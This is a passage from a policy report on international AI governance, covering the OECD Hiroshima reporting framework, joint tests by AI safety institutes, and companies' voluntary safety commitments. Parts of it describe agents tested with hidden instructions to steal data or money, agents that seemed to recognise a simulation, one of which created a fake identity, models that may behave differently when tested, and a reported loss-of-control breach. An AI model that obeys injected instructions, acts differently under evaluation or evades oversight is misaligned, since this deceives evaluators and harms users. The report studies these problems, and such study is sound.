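The work on agents is more typical of what GPAI does. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), published on September 15, draws on interviews with organisations in several regions and sectors about how they build, use and govern AI agents. Less than a week later, the UN Scientific Panel released its brief on OpenAI's loss of control in July. The Panel's brief would be more useful to a minister who wanted to know whether such agents could escape from a developer, but a company about to give an agent access to its customer records would probably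 learn more from the OECD's paper.

### What companies report under the Hiroshima process

The company reports grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which G7 leaders launched in May 2023. By the end of that year, G7 ministers had adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks, publishing reports on AI systems and helping people to recognise AI-generated content. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies were following the code, and the OECD launched a reporting framework on February 7, 2025.

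In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the first round of reports, interviewed people who had worked on them and surveyed the wider AI community. Companies answered 39 questions, in seven sections, about how they test for risks, protect their systems, handle incidents, document what their models can do, label AI-generated content, invest in safety research and help society to benefit from AI. The reports had no page limit and ran from 9 to 60 pages.

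Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (OECD, 2025), and Amazon followed in October. Meta and xAI did not take part. The number rose to 35 by late November 2026, but most of the growth came from organisations that don't build frontier models. The OECD's public list for 2026 includes Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, as well as the operator of the Paris metro and a South Korean preparatory school reporting for the second time.

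Chinese developers are missing because they are not eligible. An organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the OECD recommendation, and China does none of these. The rule makes sense for a membership organisation, but it excludes companies whose published models people around the world can download.

### Whether anyone checks

The OECD states on its list of reports that it does not review or verify them before publication, and that a listing does not certify compliance with the code. For the pilot of the current version, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat would check that an organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had provided working links, but would not assess the substance of its answers. The IAEA, by contrast, sends inspectors to check what states declare.

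Bogen and colleagues found that most of the companies' answers were too general. Companies described teams that attack their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or other figures showing how well the work went. Many did not distinguish current practices from plans. Some large developers, which had the most to report, filled their answers with links to policies published elsewhere. A company can edit a linked page at any time, so a reader may not be able to tell what it promised a year earlier.

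The questions were part of the problem because many asked only whether an organisation did something. A company could truthfully answer that it had a privacy policy without describing it. Bogen and colleagues recommended more structured questions, different guidance for developers and for companies that only use AI, and a clear statement of which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked.

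The OECD took up some of this in version 2.0, which it launched on May 28, 2026. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine checkboxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations follow a practice and see how they do it. The new version separates model developers from those who build or use applications, and it asks about AI agents. It is also simpler, to attract smaller firms. The OECD estimated during the pilot that a report takes about three to four hours. The secretariat still does not verify the answers.

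More than 50 organisations promised to complete the new version, according to the OECD's launch announcement (2026). Fewer than half had done so by late November. Mistral, the leading French developer, was among those that had not. The OECD first asked for reports by September 1 for its next analysis but has since set a new date of January 15, 2027, so some may still arrive.

The better questions have already produced useful information. Of the first 31 organisations to use version 2.0, 26 build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks. But the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that only eight described risk assessments that looked beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. The UN Scientific Panel identified the environment around a model as one of three conditions behind the July breach. Other organisations may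 assess it without reporting it, and the eight may assess it badly. Even so, regulators and customers could use these reports to decide what to ask next.

Companies that sell in Europe can reuse much of what they prepare for the EU in their Hiroshima reports. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a June 2026 comparison by the French Center for AI Safety found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that EU rules also cover. Just over half of those questions matched the EU's requirements at least partly. For a company already under EU law, the main difference is that anyone can read the Hiroshima reports.

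### What the G7 leaders left out

Meeting in Paris on May 29, G7 digital ministers commended the new version as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to AI risk more consistent. Their declaration also credited GPAI's support (G7, 2026).

Their leaders met in Evian less than three weeks later and adopted nine statements, none of them mainly about AI. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has a paragraph on frontier models. It asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks, and cybersecurity experts to share information. It does not mention the Hiroshima process or GPAI.

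An omission from a statement about economic growth is weaker evidence of how the leaders regarded GPAI than what France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said at his closing press conference. He called GPAI "an initial structure hosted at the OECD" and said that governments now had to go further (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). He wanted a new platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about security, and he announced a meeting of ministers for September. On paper, GPAI could already do most of this, and Macron himself had proposed the original panel with Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister.

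Events just before the summit help explain why he wanted something else. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). GPAI membership gave America's allies no say in the decision. At Evian, G7 leaders discussed access to frontier models directly with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the first time such executives had joined one of their working sessions.

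### Whether a club of like-minded countries helps

The strongest evidence that governments use this work comes from the OECD's side of the partnership. In November 2023 OECD countries revised their definition of an AI system. The EU put a very similar definition into the AI Act, and the Council of Europe did the same in its treaty on AI. Companies in Europe therefore have legal duties whose scope depends on wording from a non-binding OECD text. It is much harder to name a law, or a decision by a frontier company, that a GPAI report changed.

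A small group like GPAI is well suited to writing definitions, because its members can argue about technical wording without 193 delegations in the room, and others can copy the result if they like it. Costa Rica, a GPAI member, asked the UN's Global Dialogue for shared terms and a common way to report AI incidents. The OECD has already published proposals for both, so the UN could start from those. The company reports may also have helped some of the companies that wrote them. Bogen and colleagues heard that preparing a report can make a firm clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps in its policies.

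Leaving out China also makes it easier for GPAI to keep the United States as a member. The United States joined in 2020, partly to compete with China, and has stayed while keeping its distance from the UN's new bodies.

Because China is not a member, GPAI cannot settle anything that depends on Chinese cooperation. A safety standard that only American and European companies follow would not affect Chinese models, and it might give developers elsewhere an advantage. Bitter similarly argues that the G7's cooperation with the leading AI companies has a weak claim to represent the world because it excludes China. China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, and countries that belong to neither group may have to choose whose standards to adopt.

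Shared values are also a less convincing reason for excluding China since Saudi Arabia joined, though GPAI can answer that Saudi Arabia adheres to the OECD recommendation and China does not. Admitting China would probably not solve the problem, because under the consensus rule the United States and China could each block any report, and a report that both accepted might contain little of substance. GPAI is more useful as a place to prepare definitions and methods that China could later accept elsewhere, as it accepted the G20's version of the OECD principles.

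GPAI's members could ask more of the companies it can reach without creating a new body. They could use their buying power, as Aneja and Gupta suggested for the Global Dialogue, to require a Hiroshima report whose safety sections an independent auditor had checked. The G7 ministers discussed purchasing guidelines in May, though mainly as a way to get public agencies to adopt AI faster. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will have a large say in whether the reports become more demanding or lose the G7's attention.

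## Joint testing and shared safety research

Companies describe their own tests in Hiroshima reports, and nobody checks what they write, but an AI safety institute can run tests itself. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. A year later, institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network to work out how to test models together.

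### A network without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued its founding mission statement in San Francisco on November 21, 2024. The network grew out of the Seoul summit that May, where the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Its members were and still are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

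China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but took no part in the leaders' session in Seoul that produced the statement. It had no government AI safety institute at the time. Chinese institutions formed the nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, three months after the network's launch. It isn't clear whether anyone invited China to the launch in San Francisco. An invitation would have been surprising, because the American government, which hosted the event, was tightening limits on advanced chip sales to China.

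Chinese experts work with some of the network's members outside the network. China, India, Japan and South Korea took part in a regional challenge that Singapore organised to test AI models in Asian languages, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by Singaporean officials. Tanner and colleagues reported that in July 2026 a Chinese state research academy started its own initiative and called on organisations worldwide to pool their tests. If the initiative attracts members, it and the network will be developing test methods separately, and one group's results may be of little use to the other.

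In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. Britain's institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name is more accurate, since the network has mostly studied how to measure AI systems and has never declared one safe. The change may also have made it easier for the United States to stay while rejecting global governance.

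### The three exercises

The network has published three joint tests so far, the last of them in July 2025.

| | Pilot | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025, with a full report in June | July 2025 |
| Leaders | Singapore, UK, US | Singapore, with Japan and the UK | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, UK for hacking |
| Other participants | Remaining members gave input | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
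| Main models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models for each topic |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language, many of them seeking harmful answers | 156 agent tasks per language, and 119 hacking challenges |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | An AI judge and human annotators | AI judges and human annotators; for hacking, whether the agent found a hidden code |

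The United States helped lead the pilot but isn't listed as a participant in either later exercise. It did attend the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third exercise also used American code for one set of hacking challenges.

### How a small change moves a score

In the pilot, the three leading institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore measured its accuracy at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%.

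The institutes then shared their code and read the model's answers together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they traced the differences to two settings: how a program picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how long that text could be. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

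Either setting can cause a model to be marked wrong on a problem it can solve. Suppose the answer is 42, and the model works through several lines and ends with "so Maria has 42 stickers left". A scoring program that looks for a number after the words "the answer is" will find nothing and mark the problem wrong. The model will also be marked wrong if a length limit cuts it off just before that last line.

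If Singapore used all 1,319 problems in the public test, its first score implied about 133 mistakes and its corrected score about 50, so more than half of the apparent mistakes came from the set-up. Under a hypothetical law that let companies release only models scoring at least 95%, Singapore would have blocked this model before the correction and approved it afterwards. Britain's result would have been inconclusive, because its margin of error of 0.6 points included the 95% threshold.

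The institutes could fix that difference because it came from technical faults. The differences on a reading test called SQuAD2.0 were harder to resolve. Britain scored the model at 73.3 out of 100 with basic instructions and no examples, and Singapore scored it at 77.5 with four examples. The Americans got 82.7 by asking for step-by-step reasoning and spending extra time on the instructions. None of these results is wrong. The British figure is closer to what a casual user would get, while the American figure is a better guide to what someone could get with effort. For dangerous abilities, the American figure is usually more important because a serious attacker will make that effort too.

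### Testing in ten languages

Most published safety tests are in English, so the second exercise tested whether models' guardrails also work in other languages. Members translated over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third AI model judged each response, and then people fluent in the language checked the judgments (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

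On average, the human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Guardrails were usually a little weaker outside English, and in most languages they were weakest against attempts to trick the model. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

The AI judge was less reliable than the institutes wanted, disagreeing with human annotators in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, an Indian language. The most common disagreements were over responses in which the model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested talking to a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the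 test. It is impractical for people to read every response in a large test, so a judge that is too lenient will make models look safer than they are.

Translation also caused problems, and whether a prompt tests a guardrail can depend on the country. The Canadian team, which assessed the Cantonese responses, pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything under Canadian law because the copyright had expired there.

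### Testing agents

The third exercise tested the models as agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser as well as answer questions. Singapore's tests used simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden instruction to steal data or money.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. The institutes had changed the models and the tasks since the second exercise, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, even though the new figures look alarming next to the earlier ones. The institutes also counted some refusals and technical failures on harmless tasks as fails, so an agent could score badly without doing anything dangerous.

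On data leaks, however, the smaller model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that this was only because the model was less able to follow the hidden instructions in Farsi. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. A government that read only the pass rates would have wrongly concluded that the model was safer in Farsi.

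AI judges did even worse here than in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. In at least seven English cases, agents seemed to recognise that they were in a simulation. One agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as an exercise. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result is weaker evidence of how they will behave after release.

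For the hacking tests, the institutes gave two models ten attempts at each challenge. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the EU's AI Office, Britain and Australia as the three members that ran these tests. On about half of the easier challenges, the models succeeded on some attempts but not on others. A tester who tried each challenge once could easily have missed an ability that the model had. Extra attempts made the results more certain up to about five, and then helped very little.

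Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. One challenge gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The agents could still have solved these challenges in other ways, so the faults don't explain every failure, but the scores may be too low. Making the output more random hurt one model's performance but had little effect on the other's, so an institute can't safely copy the best settings for one model and use them on the next.

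The network has since turned lessons like these into its first guidance on good practice, completed around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is meant for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get a model to show its full ability and keep records that others can check. The members plan to work on agents next. Progress is slow, and no published joint exercise covers the models of 2026, but without this work a treaty limiting dangerous abilities would have no agreed way to measure them.

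### Who runs the tests and who allows them

An institute can belong to the network without being able to test a model by itself. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the records of all three joint testing exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya first annotated responses in Kiswahili and later wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise, and Singapore's system scored Kenya's tasks. Kiswahili was also among the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable.

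Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because there is no record of Canada running a model either. Both countries may have been happy with the division of work, but the documents don't show whether they were. Still, a government that has never run a test has to trust those that have. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would make joint tests slower, but more countries could check a company's claims for themselves.

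The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, but even the leading institutes need a developer's permission to test a model before its release. The American and British institutes had that permission when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The developer can also limit how long testers have and what they see. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised wanted more independent evaluators outside government, but these evaluators would need permission too.

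The results don't bind anyone, and only a member government could act on them, under its own laws. The network didn't disclose which model got which score in the second exercise or name the models in the third, so customers can't use the results to avoid the worse model. Anonymity probably makes it easier for governments to test companies' products together, but it also removes one of the few ways the tests could put pressure on a developer.

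### Agreeing on what to study

Scientists from rival countries can agree on research questions more easily than their governments can agree on tests. On April 26, 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including the United States and China, to set priorities for AI safety research. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped plan the meeting, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit two months earlier had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

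*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides AI safety research into three areas. These are assessing risks, for instance by finding better tests for dangerous abilities; building systems that do what their designers specify; and monitoring systems after release and stepping in when something goes wrong. Eight scientists, two of them from Tsinghua University in Beijing, drafted the text and revised it after several rounds of comments. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI contributed in a personal capacity, as did researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

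The Consensus leaves out policy, which must have made agreement easier. It also points to "areas of mutual interest", where competitors gain by sharing knowledge, such as methods for deciding when a risk is too high. It compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety. The comparison is helpful but too generous to the AI industry, because aviation authorities require much of the reporting on which air safety depends, and AI developers face no equivalent international requirement.

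Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with contributors from 13 countries. The updated Consensus comes with a separate report on managing the risks of agents, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026). Neither version assigns the work to anyone or provides funding for it.

### Paying for the research

Some of the money comes from the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in 2025 to fund research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. The project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round and offers grants of up to £1 million. Its funders include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Canada committed $1 million for four projects, each of which can receive up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR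 commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

OpenAI promised £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It's reasonable to ask companies to pay for research into problems that their products create. But researchers who hope for another grant may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses a funder, so companies should have no say in which projects get the money. The sums are small compared with what those companies spend on making AI more capable.

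### A CERN for AI

A shared laboratory would be a much larger commitment. People have called for a "CERN for AI" since at least 2017, but they don't all mean the same thing. The most ambitious version, which three researchers proposed in 2023 under the name MAGIC, would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would require something very like a global regulator to stop advanced development elsewhere.

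The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a more modest plan in January 2025. Europe would lead the proposed laboratory, which would be open to trusted partners such as Britain and Canada and would compete with private developers while aiming for safer systems. The think tank estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, mostly for compute.

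Governments have so far paid for much less. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres and compared the plan to CERN. That November it launched a pilot called RAISE, with €107 million, to give European scientists better access to computing power, data and expertise. RAISE's budget is about a third of one percent of the think tank's estimate, and the pilot mainly supports the use of AI in science. No group of governments has built an international laboratory for frontier AI safety.

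A cheaper option would be a computing cluster that several countries share for safety research only. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest that such a cluster could also be used to test ways of proving what a computer is being used for. As a warning, they cite ITER, a fusion project whose members include the United States, China and Russia, which is nine years behind schedule. A similar delay would be worse for AI, because chips go out of date within a few years and the members would have to replace them.

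### What rivals can safely share

Washington and Beijing each have reasons to worry about cooperating even on safety. Bucknall and colleagues group these worries into four risks: joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways; help a rival catch up; reveal secrets; or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then assessed how serious these risks are in four areas of research.

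| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much compute a developer used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country could push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster | A partner could use it to build a harmful system |
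| Evaluations | Testing models for hacking skills | A rival could learn how to get more out of its own models |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification mostly involves confirming a developer's existing claims, so it need not produce new abilities. Protocols mostly write down what both sides already know. The network has concentrated on joint evaluations, which they consider harder. This helps explain why the network works among friendly countries and would be difficult to extend to China. A joint test of whether models give false answers in Mandarin would still be fairly safe, but one on biological weapons would not.

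Their analysis compares the dangers of cooperation but doesn't try to measure the benefits. An area may be safe for rivals to work on together because it contains little worth stealing, and a protocol that reveals nothing may not achieve much. The best case is a technique that is simple to explain and protects both sides. For example, in the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the basic design of its permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. This didn't reveal how the weapons worked, and the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had locks too.

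Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a method to stop AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval might be shared in the same way. But safety and capability are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear weapons. For example, developers train models on human ratings of their answers partly so that the models refuse harmful requests, but this training also makes the models much more useful. A country that shares such a technique therefore helps its rival build more useful models as well as safer ones.

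## What governments and companies have promised, and what binds them

Developers are free to ignore the results of a joint test or a shared research agenda, so any constraint on them has to come from promises or law. The table ranks the main commitments from weakest to strongest, based on what happens to someone who breaks them. The Hiroshima reports are about as strong as the company commitments made in Seoul; both are voluntary and unverified.

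| Commitment | Who made it or must obey it | What it requires | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023 to 2026 | Up to 87 countries and the EU | Cooperation in general terms | Nobody | Criticism at most |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Publishing a safety framework and following it | Nobody officially | Bad publicity |
| US Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | Nothing, since it only offers a government review | US security agencies | Nothing in the order |
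| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | States that ratify it | Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The parties, from one another's reports | No penalty in the treaty |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Large frontier developers | Publishing a framework, following it and reporting serious incidents | California | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU | Documentation, plus testing and incident reports for the most powerful models | European Commission | Fines, or withdrawal of the model from the EU market |

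### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, declared that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said they would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the International AI Safety Report, and would each develop domestic policies in response. They added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances, so no government had to adopt any particular policy.

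Ministers were much more specific at the AI Seoul Summit six months later. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help people outside government make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris. None of the four summits came closer to writing a rule. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

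The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued in Paris in February 2025, contained no thresholds. It covered only civilian uses of AI, and its priorities were access to the technology, jobs and sustainability. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added little to them. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union among the signatories. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain, which had started the summits to discuss dangerous AI, complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

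A year later in New Delhi, both countries endorsed the summit's declaration. The AI Impact Summit (2026) listed 87 countries as endorsing it, including Russia and Iran, along with the EU and a UN agency for rural development. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the text. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, mostly to describe platforms and guidelines that the governments "take note of". The governments came closest to the concerns of Bletchley when they agreed that understanding "the potential security aspects" of AI remains important.

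The number of countries endorsing the summit declaration tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and the content on frontier risk almost disappeared. Cihon, Maas and Kemp had warned of this trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Another explanation is that each host chose the theme. India wanted to emphasise economic development and inclusion, as The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) pointed out, and most of the countries it invited have no frontier developers. Several governments kept working on frontier risk through their AI safety institutes. But neither of the declarations after Seoul returned to the thresholds that ministers had promised there, and because no one was responsible for following up, governments didn't have to explain the omission.

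### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made more concrete promises than governments did. On May 21, 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework sets out which severe risks the company looks for, the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and what the company will do if a model reaches one. For example, a company might set a threshold at a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft of its weights, and judge whether they reduce the risk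 enough. If no safeguards can, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policies).

The promise is strongly worded, but the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. Governments may help to define the thresholds "as appropriate", but the commitments don't assign any outside body to read the frameworks or hear complaints. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of several kinds of AI governance, found that no forum exists where these companies must justify their safety decisions, and that competition erodes the commitments because once one company lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

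By late 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. The number of developers with a published framework was still 12 in *Silent Revision*, a study published in September (Zhu, 2026). Some important developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, never joined the commitments.

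### How researchers have scored the companies

The Seoul commitments repeat much of what American companies had already promised the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides those earlier promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers separately scored each of 16 companies using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the scores and discussed the rest with their co-authors.

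The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had joined a year after most of the others. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information about their models with the government.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company has good reasons not to publish every detail of its security, and most of the promises didn't require it to publish anything. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because many made no such models and passed automatically. But the wording of the promises is also part of the problem, since two careful readers disagreed on a quarter of the scores. One promise was to "advance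 privacy", which almost any company will do in some way.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked at the frameworks that came out of Seoul. The researchers, from a nonprofit called SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. These numbers look terrible, but the benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the other industries had decades to develop their practices. A fairer comparison is with what some AI company already promises. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. (SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, as the researchers disclosed.)

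The findings about the companies' wording are more useful than the rankings. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, without naming who would decide. Some planned to judge a model's risk relative to what competitors had already released, which would let the whole industry lower its standards. xAI removed specific thresholds that had appeared in a draft of its framework before publishing the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability.

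Companies can reasonably revise a framework as they learn more, and the Seoul text allows this if they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Zhu tested whether they do by comparing every public version of the 12 frameworks with what each company announced about its revisions. Companies had failed to disclose 64% of the material changes by a strict standard, and 30% by a lenient one that accepts a general description of the kind of commitment that changed. Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave a weakening undisclosed (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

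Zhu's result is stronger evidence against the voluntary system than a low score, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a good framework contains. The companies had promised to be open about changes, and mostly they weren't. Weakening a commitment isn't always a mistake, since some early promises may have been impractical, but outsiders can't judge a change they don't know about. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also reported in July 2026 that the largest companies had weakened important commitments. It gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

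### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro, a new model that was arguably the most capable available at the time, free of charge. Google published nothing about its safety tests. Companies usually publish such information in a model card, a document that describes what a model can do and how they tested it. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no card because the release was "experimental". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported critics' view that releasing the model without a card broke Google's promises to the White House and at Seoul.

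Google published a model card on April 16, about three weeks after the release, that did not mention outside testers. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, tracked the later changes to the card in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. On April 28 Google added that there had been outside testers, but did not name them. By June it had still not named them or disclosed whether any government was involved.

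Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August, published by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling all its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute was among those that had tested the model. But Google acknowledged that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

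Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is in question. In Seoul, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google maintained that it had done so. The companies also promised to report on their models publicly but set no deadline, so a model card published three weeks late doesn't clearly violate the text. Google's "experimental" label is a poor excuse, because the public could use the model whatever Google called it, and a promise that a company can avoid by choosing a label doesn't really bind it.

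The lawmakers had a better case on outside testing. Companies promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Google could have met this promise with one sentence in the model card, but it provided that sentence only after five months and a public letter. Google denied the charge, no authority could rule on it, and the company faced no penalty.

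### The first treaty on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, in May 2024. Eleven countries from outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped to negotiate it. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature that September. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, while China took no part.

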